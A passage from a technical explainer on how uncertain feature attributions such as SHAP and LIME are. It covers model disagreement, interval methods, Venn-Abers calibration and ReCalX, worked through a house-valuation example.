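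Two cases beside a winding stretch of boundary count as less similar than two equally close cases beside a straight stretch. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers this similarity.

The variance for a new case depends on its similarity to the cases already explained and on the noise in their explanations, which can come from BayesSHAP's intervals or from reruns. With a single explained neighbour, and similarities scaled so that identical cases get 1, the variance is

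1 − k² / (1 + σ²)

where k is the similarity and σ² the noise. If k is 0.9 and the noise is 0.1, the variance is 0.26. If a winding boundary lowers k to 0.5, it rises to 0.77. Endless sampling would remove the noise, but the variances would fall only to 0.19 and 0.75. To reduce them further, the user would have to explain more cases close to the new one.

In an artificial example with a boundary that oscillates faster towards the middle, GPEC's uncertainty was highest in the middle, while that of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP was fairly uniform. Hill and colleagues also simplified real classifiers step by step and checked whether the uncertainty fell. For a model of German loan applications, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.018. On images of digits and clothes, however, the uncertainty from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP fell as well,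 perhaps because simpler networks are easier to approximate with a line.

These tests show that GPEC responds to complicated boundaries, as it was designed to. They don't check whether an interval based on its variance would contain the right attribution as often as stated. GPEC also works only for classifiers so far, so the agency could use it when predicting whether a house will sell within a month, but not when predicting the price.

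Even for a classifier, a low GPEC uncertainty does not show that a prediction is reliable. Suppose the model's boundary between quick and slow sales is straight, and a house lies exactly on it. Similar houses will have similar explanations, so GPEC's uncertainty will be low once enough of them have been explained. But the model gives the house a 50% chance of selling within a month, which is as uncertain as a yes-or-no prediction can be.

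## Would another equally good model give the same attributions?

Floor area's share of 57.5 comes from one trained model. If the agency trained that model on a different sample of sales, or switched to another kind of model with the same accuracy, floor area might get 49 or 63. Running SHAP or LIME for longer removes sampling error for a fixed model, but not this variation between models.

Whether it matters that another model would give different attributions depends on what the user wants to know. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish model auditing from scientific inquiry. An auditor asks how this model arrived at 350, so only this model's attributions matter, and its 57.5 for floor area is not wrong just because another model would have given 63. A researcher who asks what makes houses expensive is using the model as a stand-in for the market. The finite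 training data and the choice of model then add uncertainty, because the agency could easily have ended up with a different model.

### Two records of one floor area

Suppose the agency has two floor areas for every house, one from the estate agent and one from the land registry. The two have a correlation of 0.99 and typically differ by about four square metres. A certain house is 50 square metres larger than average on both records. Three linear models add 1 (a thousand, as before) per square metre, but they divide this weight differently:

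| Model | Share of agent's record | Share of registry's record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which uses only the agent's record | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B, which uses only the registry's record | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| C, which gives each record half the weight | 25 | 25 | 50 |

All three models predict the same price for this house and nearly the same price for every other house. If actual prices vary around model A's predictions with a standard deviation of 24, A's typical error is 24.0 and B's is 24.4. It would be hard to tell the models apart by testing them on past sales.

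Suppose we fit an ordinary regression to 100 such sales, with floor areas that have a standard deviation of 30. The 95% confidence interval is about ±8 for the two records' combined share, but about ±56 for either record's share alone. The 90% prediction interval stays at roughly ±40, because it depends mostly on the scatter of prices. So the attributions can be almost useless for describing the market even when the valuation is as reliable as usual.

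The attributions disagree because SHAP runs each model on altered copies of the house. The marginal version of SHAP combines this house's agent record with the registry records of other houses, which produces imaginary houses whose floor area is 150 square metres in one record and 100 in the other. Models A and B value these houses very differently, and no sale can show which model is right.

The conditional version of SHAP largely avoids the problem. Knowing one record almost reveals the other, so each gets about 25 in all three models. That is sensible for someone studying the market, but it would mislead an auditor of model A, who would see half the credit go to a number the model never uses.

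### How often does the order of features change?

Many different models can be equally accurate. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that, because of this effect, no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful (match the model), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every feature in order) all at once when some features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated like the two floor areas.

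In the proof, retraining can produce either model A, which relies more on the agent's record, or model B, which relies more on the registry's. A complete ranking has to rank one record above the other, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining is wrong for one of the two models.

How unevenly a single model splits importance between two correlated features depends on how it learns. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of the two features, it captures most of the signal they share, so later trees gain little from using the other. For an idealized version of this process, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two importances, where ρ is the correlation. The ratio is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 50 at 0.99. Random forests train their trees independently, so the importances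 even out as the number of trees grows.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. Interchangeable features then tie, so the ranking is no longer complete, but it fairly describes what the data can show.

*RoSHAP* describes three models trained on different splits of a cancer dataset. All three classified their test cases perfectly, but SHAP ranked different genes at the top for each model. Allowing ties in the rankings would have been useful here, because a laboratory that followed up the top genes from one run would have spent some of its money on genes that ranked high only because of how the data were split. In a simulation with ten real signals among 1,000 features, a single SHAP run gave the strongest signal an importance of zero. Refitting the model on 1,000 bootstrap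 samples, which redraw the training cases at random with replacement, put that signal first.

Neural networks trained on the same data that differ only in their random starting weights often have similar accuracy but markedly different attributions, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026).

Equally good models do not always get different attributions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 models of similar accuracy from two model families on wine-quality data, and LIME's top feature was the same for practically every wine. SHAP's top feature varied more between models, so some of LIME's consistency may come from its simple surrogates. A small dataset with little redundancy also leaves models fewer ways to differ.

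The kind of model also matters. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between pairs of models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as tree-based and linear ones. In one example, a tree-based model and logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason in the explanation is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for logistic regression.

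Interactions between features explain part of this gap. A linear model cannot represent a bonus like the 15 that appeared only when both floor area and age were known, so it spreads the credit differently. More training data won't change that. The 35.4% needs some care because the models predicted only yes-or-no classes, so two models could agree on "high risk" while one gave a probability of 55% and the other 95%.

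### Three ways to build an interval

Marx and colleagues built intervals for researchers who want to learn about the world. They assume that the set of models they consider includes a true model, which describes how outcomes really depend on the features, but that nobody knows which one it is. The interval is meant to contain the true model's attribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If no model in the set is true, the interval is for the attribution of the best one available.

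One method takes the range of attributions over all near-optimal models. It relies on results from learning theory that limit how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its expected loss on new cases. Suppose that, with 95% probability, the difference is at most 0.05 for every model in the set, and that the best-fitting model has a training loss of 1.00. The argument then takes three steps:

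1. The best-fitting model's expected loss is at most 1.05.
2. The true model has the lowest expected loss of all, so its expected loss is also at most 1.05.
3. The true model's training loss is therefore at most 1.10.

The researcher can discard every model with a training loss above 1.10 and report the interval between the lowest and highest attributions among the rest. Whatever the true model is, at least 95% of datasets will give an interval that contains its attribution. The two extremes are hard to find, so Marx and colleagues train models for both a low loss and an extreme attribution, and vary the balance between these goals. This search is approximate and can miss the real extremes, which would make the interval too narrow.

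A Bayesian method replaces the worst case with a prior over models. The researcher draws models from the posterior and computes the attribution for each. With 199 draws, the interval runs from the 5th smallest attribution to the 195th. If the prior is right and the draws come from the exact posterior, the true model's attribution behaves like one more draw. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, it then has at least a 190 in 200 (95%) chance of falling inside the interval, given the actual dataset. For a neural network, exact draws usually require too much computation.

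The conformal method needs a prior but no posterior. It adapts ordinary conformal prediction, with imaginary housing markets in place of held-out sales:

1. Draw a model from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Keep the features of the real houses, and let the drawn model generate a price for each.
3. Train a new model on these artificial prices, in the same way as on the real ones.
4. Record the distance between the attributions of the drawn model and the newly trained one.

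After 99 repetitions, the researcher takes the 95th smallest distance. If it is 12, the interval for floor area is 57.5 ± 12. The 95% guarantee is an average over the prior and the datasets that could have arisen, so the probability may be lower for the researcher's actual dataset.

### A test with three features

Marx and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data generated by known linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew the coefficients of 100 such models from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each dataset had 100 examples. The target was 95% coverage of the mean absolute Shapley value, which is the average size of a feature's share, ignoring its sign.

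| Method | Needs a prior | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refitting | no | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Range over near-optimal models | no | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| Posterior quantiles | yes, with exact posterior draws | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Conformal simulation | yes | 0.96 | 1.05 |

Plain refitting fits 100 models to the data, explains each one, and reports how much their attributions vary. Its intervals were narrow and missed the truth about half the time. The likely cause is ridge regression, the fitting method in this test, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. If the true coefficients of the two correlated features are 1 and 0, then 0.5 and 0.5 fit almost as well and halve the penalty. Ridge regression therefore pulls every refit towards the same even split, giving them similar but wrong attributions. The same could happen to an agency that retrained its model 100 times.

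The range over near-optimal models always contained the true importance, but that is easy to achieve with a width of 3.93. Under the distribution from which the true models came, 95% of the importances are below about 1.56. Someone who knew that distribution could have reported 0 to 1.56 every time, without any data, and been right in about 95% of cases. The method's range is so much wider because it doesn't use that distribution and its guarantee has to hold for any true model in the set.

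The posterior quantiles did best, but they depended on the prior. When Marx and colleagues drew the true coefficients from around 1 but kept the prior centred on 0, the quantiles' coverage fell to 0.75. When only the prior's variance was wrong, coverage was 0.96. The conformal intervals had coverage of 0.99 and 0.98 in these two cases, but their guarantee also assumes the right prior, so some other mistake in the prior could still make their coverage too low.

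On real data, the conformal intervals were sometimes narrow enough to be useful. In a dataset on car fuel consumption, engine displacement, horsepower and weight clearly had high importance. For a protein dataset, the intervals did not show which features mattered most. Both results depend on a prior over a neural network's weights, and it is hard to say what a realistic prior would look like.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, use no prior. They construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP value that the true average outcome would have if it could be explained directly. Explaining a fitted model and averaging the results doesn't give a valid standard confidence interval, because the model's errors carry over into the average and shrink too slowly. They correct for these errors using the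 differences between actual outcomes and the model's predictions, which requires labelled data. They also replace the absolute value, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

These intervals reach their stated coverage only in large samples, and only if the underlying estimates improve quickly enough. They also describe a feature's average importance over a population, so the agency couldn't use them to judge how uncertain the 57.5 for one house is. For a single input, Whitehouse and colleagues point to an earlier method that needs more assumptions and converges more slowly.

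### Intervals from a few imaginary cases

Retraining a model many times takes a lot of computation, and people who have studied a particular decision tree's structure may not want a new one. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the tree fixed and ask how much its SHAP values could have differed if the training data had included a few more cases.

Suppose the agency uses a tree to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Each leaf, or end point of the tree, holds a group of past sales, and its predicted probability is the fraction of them that were quick. If n of the N sales in a leaf were quick, adding m cases with unknown outcomes puts the fraction somewhere between

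n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m).

A prediction of 60% could come from 30 quick sales out of 50 or from 3 out of 5. Two extra cases could move the first prediction to between 58% and 62%, and the second to between 43% and 71%.

A feature's SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf probabilities, with weights that depend on the tree's structure, the input and the background data. To find the lowest possible SHAP value, the method adds the imaginary cases one at a time, choosing the leaf and outcome that lower the value most. For a single tree, this procedure finds the exact minimum, because further cases in the same leaf have less and less effect. The method finds the highest value in the same way, choosing the leaf and outcome that raise it most. For a random forest, the method gives an interval that may be wider than the exact one. A milder version spreads the imaginary cases over the leaves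 at random and averages the endpoints.

Zhu and colleagues show how a doctor might use the intervals. For a patient whom a tree classifies as non-diabetic, two imaginary cases give glucose a share between 0.133 and 0.141 in size, and body mass index a share between 0.122 and 0.135. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear which feature matters more. Age's share is at most 0.073, so both features clearly matter more than age.

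To validate the intervals, Zhu and colleagues retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the range of each feature's SHAP values. For each test case, they checked whether the features with wider intervals also had wider ranges under retraining. Across four datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees and between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests. The correlation was probably weaker for single trees because retraining can change which features a tree uses and where it splits them, while the intervals are calculated with both held fixed.

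For forests, the intervals therefore seem to indicate which attributions are fragile, and they take little computation, but they are not 95% intervals of any kind. A rank correlation ignores scale, so it could be high even if every interval were ten times too narrow. The user also chooses the number of imaginary cases, and the method doesn't link that number to a coverage rate. Bootstrap retraining is an imperfect benchmark too. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) warns that datasets resampled from the same original are not independent, so the usual variance formula understates how much explanations would vary with fresh data.

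In the forests, cases with wider attribution intervals tended to have less decisive predictions. The correlation between average interval width and the gap between the two class probabilities ranged from −0.46 to −0.74. The width and the gap both come from the same leaf probabilities, so a user could learn as much about the prediction from the forest's predicted probability.

### From explanations to claims about customers

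Researchers often treat the attributions of one model as findings about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers used explanations as evidence about the data themselves, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. The figure was 16.1% in leading journals.

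To measure this risk, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, with known relationships between features and outcome. They varied the number of features, their correlation, and the number of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they searched several families of models for the best one, explained it, and scored the explanation in two ways. Direction alignment is how often the explanation correctly shows whether raising or lowering a feature would raise or lower the outcome. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' estimated and true importance.

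Both scores were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment dropped to about 0.5, which means it got much of the ranking wrong. LIME's direction alignment also dropped to about 0.5, which is about what guessing would give, since there are only two possible directions. Someone with a single real dataset cannot tell from the explanation whether theirs is one of the bad ones.

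A five-percentage-point increase in a model's test accuracy went with a gain of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment. But Wang and colleagues found that feature rankings could still differ widely among the ten best models for each dataset, which were all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. Correlation between features was the main property of the data that made explanations worse. Averaging SHAP values over the ten models improved direction alignment somewhat but did not eliminate the bad cases.

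Disagreement between those models' explanations was a useful warning sign. The more closely their SHAP rankings agreed, the better the rankings matched the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets (0.70 for LIME). Agreement between the models' predictions was barely correlated with how well the rankings matched the truth (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME). Agreement between explanations was much less useful for judging whether they gave the correct direction of each feature's effect, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

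An agency that wants to tell sellers what buyers value could train ten good models of different kinds and compare their rankings. If the rankings conflict, it should not publish any of them. Agreement would give it a better case, but the ridge regressions in Marx and colleagues' test also agreed, and they shared a bias. Using different kinds of model reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. They cite a study in which Zhang and Luo used SHAP to pick out features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then applied causal forests, a method designed to estimate the effects of interventions, to those features.

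## Can calibration give explanations trustworthy intervals?

The simplest way to show reliability alongside an explanation is to print the prediction interval beside the SHAP values. The agency already has SHAP values of 57.5 for floor area and 12.5 for age, and an interval of 310 to 390 from its 99 held-out sales. Printing them together changes neither method, so the interval keeps its 90% guarantee and the SHAP values still add up to the prediction.

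A buyer who sees this page still can't tell how precise the 57.5 is, or whether the range of 310 to 390 could be narrower. Yapicioglu and colleagues recalibrate the interval on held-out cases increasingly similar to the one being predicted and record how much it shrinks. If the interval narrowed from ±40 to ±28 when the agency used only similar houses, part of the original width would come from pooling dissimilar houses.

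With a classifier, the two numbers on the page can conflict. If only 75% of the held-out houses with a predicted probability of 90% sold within a month, the agency could print 75% beside SHAP values that still add up to 90%. The agency could avoid this by calibrating the model first and then explaining the calibrated output.

### Two probabilities for one house

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Calibrated Explanations*. They question the value of basing decisions on explanations of a poorly calibrated model. For classifiers, they use Venn-Abers calibration, which Vovk and Petej introduced in 2012.

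Venn-Abers calibration relies on isotonic regression, which turns a model's scores into probabilities that never fall as the score rises. Isotonic regression groups held-out cases by score and starts from how often the outcome occurs in each group. If a group has a lower frequency than its lower-scoring neighbour, isotonic regression merges the two and gives both the pooled frequency.

Suppose the agency has these held-out houses near the new one:

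| Score compared with the new house | Houses | Sold within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly lower | 17 | 11 (64.7%) |
| The same | 3 | 2 (66.7%) |
| Slightly higher | 19 | 14 (73.7%) |

The frequencies already rise with the score. Venn-Abers calibration now adds the new house to the data and fits the regression twice, once for each possible outcome:

1. If the new house sells slowly, the middle group has 2 quick sales out of 4, or 50%. This is below the 64.7% of the group with lower scores, so the two merge. Together they have 13 quick sales out of 21, which gives a probability of 0.62.
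2. If the new house sells quickly, the middle group has 3 out of 4, or 75%. This is above the 73.7% of the group with higher scores, so these two merge. They have 17 out of 23, which gives 0.74.

(This assumes that groups further away have frequencies below 62% or above 74%, so that they stay separate.)

For a single number, the method combines the two probabilities, p₀ and p₁:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 0.74 / (1 − 0.62 + 0.74) = 0.66

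The result, 0.66, is slightly below the midpoint of 0.68 because the formula makes two possible losses equal. If the house sells quickly, the right probability of a quick sale was 0.74, and 0.66 is 89% of that. If it sells slowly, the right probability of a slow sale was 0.38, and the forecast's 0.34 is also 89% of that. Under a logarithmic score, the forecaster therefore loses the same amount in both cases, compared with using the right probability.

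One of the two fits used the outcome the house will actually have. That fit treats the new house just like the held-out ones, so its probability is calibrated if all the houses are exchangeable. Nobody knows which fit it is until the house sells. The calibration guarantee concerns frequencies over many houses with the same calibrated probability, and one of those houses may have a damp cellar and a real chance of only 30%. Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) therefore overstate the guarantee when they write in *Fast Calibrated Explanations* that the interval must contain the true probability.

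The gap between 0.62 and 0.74 is wide because the calibrator has little data near this score. With 1,000 held-out houses at the same score instead of three, the two probabilities would differ by at most 0.001. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the range as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which grows when the calibrator overfits. An outcome can still be hard to predict when the range is narrow, since a range of 0.49 to 0.51 means that both outcomes are about equally likely.

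### How a weight gets its interval

Calibrated Explanations changes one feature at a time and repeats the calibration for each altered copy. If the feature is a category, such as the type of heating, the method tries every other category. For a number, it follows these steps:

1. A decision tree with a single split picks a threshold. Suppose the house has 150 square metres and the threshold is 120, so the explanation contains the rule "floor area above 120".
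2. The method takes the held-out houses on the other side of the threshold and finds the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their floor areas.
3. It makes three copies of the house with these floor areas and leaves everything else unchanged.
4. It runs the model and the Venn-Abers calibration on each copy, then averages the results.

The calibrated probabilities of a quick sale might be:

| Floor area of the copy | p₀ | p₁ | Combined |
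|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The weight of floor area is the calibrated probability for the real house minus the average for the copies, or 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. Subtracting the copies' average upper bound gives the lower end of the weight's interval, 0.66 − 0.56 = 0.10, and subtracting their average lower bound gives the upper end, 0.66 − 0.44 = 0.22. The explanation would show that a floor area above 120 raises the probability of a quick sale by 16 percentage points, with a range of 10 to 22.

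The calculation treats 0.66 as exact, although the house has its own range of 0.62 to 0.74. If we allowed for both ranges, the difference could be anywhere from 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06 to 0.74 − 0.44 = 0.30, a range twice as wide as the published interval.

These weights also differ in meaning from SHAP values. Each shows how the prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same, so the weights need not add up to any particular total. In the original valuation example, hiding only floor area lowers the value from 350 to 285, and hiding only age lowers it to 330. The one-at-a-time weights would be 65 and 20, which total 85 for a gap of 70 because each weight includes the full interaction of 15.

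In an example with real data, Löfström and colleagues explain a calibrated probability of about 0.6 that a patient has diabetes. A glucose level above 106.5 adds 0.11. The patient's young age and small number of pregnancies each subtract about 0.07. The interval for blood pressure includes zero, so it is unclear whether that feature matters.

The method can also skip the subtraction and show the calibrated range for each alternative. For the house, it would show a probability between 0.44 and 0.56 if the floor area were 120 or less. This version is easier to interpret because the reader can compare that range directly with the one for the real house.

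### From probabilities to prices

House prices need a different calibrator, and *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) uses a conformal predictive distribution. Unlike split conformal prediction, this method keeps the sign of each error. A held-out house that sold for 20 more than its valuation has an error of +20, and one that sold for 20 less has an error of −20. The agency sorts its 99 errors and adds each to the new prediction of 350. These 99 prices divide the scale into 100 intervals, and if the houses are exchangeable, the actual price is equally likely to fall into any of those intervals.

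The probability that the price is at most y is then

Q(y) = (i + τ) / (q + 1)

where q is the number of held-out sales, i is how many of the 99 prices lie below y, and τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point within the piece. (Ties need a slightly longer formula.) The distribution has several uses:

- For a 90% prediction interval, the agency takes the 5th and the 95th price. If the corresponding errors are −38 and +42, the interval runs from 312 to 392.
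- For a corrected prediction, it takes the median. If the middle error is +2, the model tends to value houses slightly too low, and the prediction becomes 352.
- For the probability that the house sells for 375 or less, it counts the prices below 375. If there are 85, the probability is between 85% and 86%.

To explain a price, the method replaces the combined probability with the median and the two Venn-Abers probabilities with the ends of the interval. If the copies with smaller floor areas have an average prediction of 290, their median is 292 and their interval runs from 252 to 332. Floor area then gets a weight of 352 − 292 = 60, with a range of 20 to 100. If changing the age gives an average prediction of 335, age gets a weight of 15, with a range of −25 to 55.

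Both ranges are 80 wide, the same as the house's prediction interval, because the method adds the same 99 errors to every prediction. The published example has the same pattern. For a house in California with a median prediction of about $285,000, the 90% interval runs from $215,000 to $370,000. Its northern location lowers the price by about $95,000, with a range of $30,000 to $180,000. Löfström and colleagues note that the intervals for all features have similar widths and that every interval except the one for location includes the median prediction, which corresponds to a weight of zero. They conclude that the other features may push the price in either direction.

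The range of 20 to 100 for floor area mostly reflects how much individual house prices vary, not how well anyone knows the effect of size. Even if a million sales showed that the larger floor area adds exactly 60 on average, the range would stay about 80 wide. In the second town, where prices vary more, the same weight would have a range about 200 wide. The interval therefore expresses predictive uncertainty about an imaginary smaller house rather than attribution uncertainty.

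The widths can differ between features if the agency divides each error by an estimate of the case's difficulty. The software offers four such estimates, including the distance to similar houses and the spread of their prices. Using these estimates made explanations of prices about four to seven times slower in the experiments.

Running SHAP on the calibrated median instead changes little. The plain method adds the same 2 to every prediction, so the base value rises to 282 and the shares stay at 57.5 and 12.5. This probably explains why calibration made almost no difference to the stability of LIME and SHAP in the same experiments.

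Löfström and colleagues combine the two calibrators to estimate the probability that a price stays below a threshold. They split the held-out sales in half and build the predictive distribution from one half. For each sale in the other half, this distribution gives a probability that the price is at most 375, and the sales record shows whether it was. Venn-Abers calibration uses these probabilities as scores and the records as outcomes, and returns two probabilities for the new house. The split is necessary because the distribution would give biased probabilities for the sales used to build it.

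Venn-Abers calibration can also work on prices directly. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (2026) extends it to outcomes without an upper or lower limit, which requires an element of conformal prediction. The resulting point predictions were somewhat better than those of standard regression methods when the training set was large.

### Stable on every run, less so after retraining

Calibrated Explanations uses fixed percentiles instead of random perturbations, so its explanations hardly change between runs. On 25 classification datasets, Löfström and colleagues explained the same 20 cases 30 times with different random seeds, and the weights were identical apart from rounding errors.

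They then retrained and recalibrated the model 30 times on new samples of the data. On the diabetes data, the weight of a patient's most important feature had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 percentage points, depending on the kind of model. That is larger than the weight of glucose in the earlier example, which was 11 points. Löfström and colleagues call the method fairly robust because the model's own probabilities varied about as much. This is a fair defence if the explanation is meant to describe one particular model, but it is less reassuring for a doctor who wants to know how glucose relates to diabetes.

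The regression experiments used California house prices, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with 500 calibration cases and 100 repetitions. The first two rows of the table give the standard deviation of the top feature's weight, calculated from the published variances:

| | Calibrated Explanations, price | Calibrated Explanations, threshold | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | 0 | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0 |
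| New model and calibration data | 0.089 | 0.184 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

The threshold column is in probabilities and the others are in scaled prices, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Among the methods that explain prices, Calibrated Explanations changed the most after retraining. Some of this change may come from the decision tree, which can pick a different threshold for each new dataset. Löfström and colleagues point out that only their weights come with uncertainty intervals, but they did not report how often those intervals contained the weights from the retrained models. They measured speed and stability, and based their claim of reliability on the known properties of the calibrators.

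The fast variant does most of the computation before explaining any predictions. For each feature, it makes several copies of the calibration data, scrambles that feature or adds noise to it, and fits a separate calibrator. To explain the prediction for a house, it runs the unchanged house through the ordinary calibrator and each feature's calibrator. A feature's weight is the difference between the ordinary calibrator's result and the result from that feature's calibrator.

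On the 25 classification datasets, this reduced the average time per explanation from 0.22 to 0.002 seconds. A few slow datasets dominate that average, and the median speed-up was about 30-fold. Setup takes about 25 times as long as before, but still only about a thousandth of a second.

In exchange, the user loses rules with conditions such as "floor area above 120", and the explanation cannot show what would happen under an alternative or combine two features. Löfström and colleagues acknowledge that it is of little use for ordinary price predictions, because the weights have the same relative sizes for every house. On these tasks, the fast variant's explanations changed less after retraining than those from LIME or SHAP, but this stability is less impressive because the explanations hardly depend on the house.

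### Does the guarantee cover the weights?

The calibrated prediction for the real house has a guarantee because the house is assumed to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. The weights also depend on altered copies of the house, which are not exchangeable with the held-out houses because they are artificial and may combine features in ways that never occur in reality. Löfström and colleagues acknowledge in the regression paper that the intervals for the weights "do not necessarily provide the same guarantees".

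For example, if the method changes only the estate agent's figure for the house with two records of its floor area, the copy resembles no held-out sale, so we can't use those sales to check whether the copy's interval is right.

Löfström and colleagues expect the model and the calibrator to detect that such a case is strange, though perhaps to get the degree wrong. Even this seems optimistic for the plain versions of the method. Venn-Abers calibration uses only the model's score, so a bizarre copy with a common score gets the same two probabilities as ordinary houses with that score. The price version adds the same 99 errors to every prediction. A difficulty estimate based on distance would widen the interval for a bizarre copy, but the agency would have used ordinary houses to learn how much to widen it.

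The fast variant has the opposite mismatch. It alters the calibration data but leaves the house unchanged, so the house is not exchangeable with the cases used to build the special calibrators.

More realistic copies would help, but it would still be unclear what value the interval should contain. Checking a 90% guarantee requires counting how often the intervals contain the right value. The right weight for floor area could be the effect of making this house smaller, which nobody observes. It could also be the average difference between large and small houses, but large houses differ from small ones in other ways too. The calibrated range for the real house, however, can be checked against the sale price when the house sells.

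### Calibrating the model on altered inputs

LIME and SHAP also depend on altered copies, and a model that is calibrated on ordinary inputs may be badly calibrated on these. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) study this problem in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They give each altered copy the true label of its original so that they can measure calibration on altered inputs. If a calibrated network gives "dog" a probability of 80% for many photographs with half their patches hidden, 80% of the original photographs should show dogs.

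Their main theorem concerns the predictive power of a set of features, which is how much the model's average loss falls when it sees those features' real values instead of altered values for every feature. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. The theorem shows that predictive power equals the information the model's outputs carry about the true class, minus the calibration error of those outputs, plus a correction for a poor starting prediction when every feature is altered.

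If a model gives a probability of 90% to cases of which only 70% turn out positive, its calibration error is about 0.15. Now suppose that asking price and season each carry 0.25 units of information about whether a house sells within a month. The model is calibrated when it sees only the asking price but has an error of 0.15 when it sees only the season. Leaving aside the correction, which is the same for both, asking price has a predictive power of 0.25 and season only 0.10. An importance ranking would therefore put asking price far ahead of season, even though the two are equally informative.

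For a single explanation, Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the mean squared difference between the actual attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

2 × CE + √(8 × log(1/δ))

where CE is the largest calibration error over all the sets of features. This bound is too loose to be useful. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them can never exceed 4. The bound therefore holds automatically, whatever the calibration error is. The argument that calibration matters for individual explanations has to rest on the experiments.

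Their remedy, ReCalX, adapts temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling uses unaltered held-out cases to choose a number T, then divides a classifier's internal scores by it. In the earlier example of an overconfident model, T = 2 would turn log-odds of 2.2 back into 1.1, and a probability of 90% into 75%. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so neither does the predicted class. ReCalX learns ten values of T, one for inputs with up to 10% of their features altered, one for 10% to 20%, and so on. Decker and colleagues fitted each value on 200 labelled cases with ten altered copies of each.

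The table shows the largest calibration error of four image classifiers when the method hides pixels by setting them to zero:

| Network | Original | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the error for one of the four networks, since a temperature that suits complete photographs may not suit photographs with most pixels missing. On tabular data, it increased the largest error in seven of eight comparisons. ReCalX reduced that error in all eight, by 7% to 92%.

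The explanations improved as well. Decker and colleagues removed features in order of their average SHAP importance and retrained the model without them. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three features increased the loss by 24% with the original ranking and by 33% with the ReCalX ranking, so the top features in the ReCalX ranking evidently mattered more. Explanations of images also changed less when the researchers modified the input slightly.

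In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) also report that, after recalibration, explanations agreed better with the parts of images that people consider important. This is weaker evidence, because a faithful explanation of the wolf classifier should highlight the snow, even though people would look at the animal.

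ReCalX also changes what is being explained, because the SHAP values add up to the recalibrated probability instead of the original model's. That suits someone who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome, but an auditor checking how the deployed model reached a prediction of 90% needs the original outputs, including any overconfidence. ReCalX improves the attributions but does not produce intervals to show how precise they are.

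### A guarantee about the model's own answer

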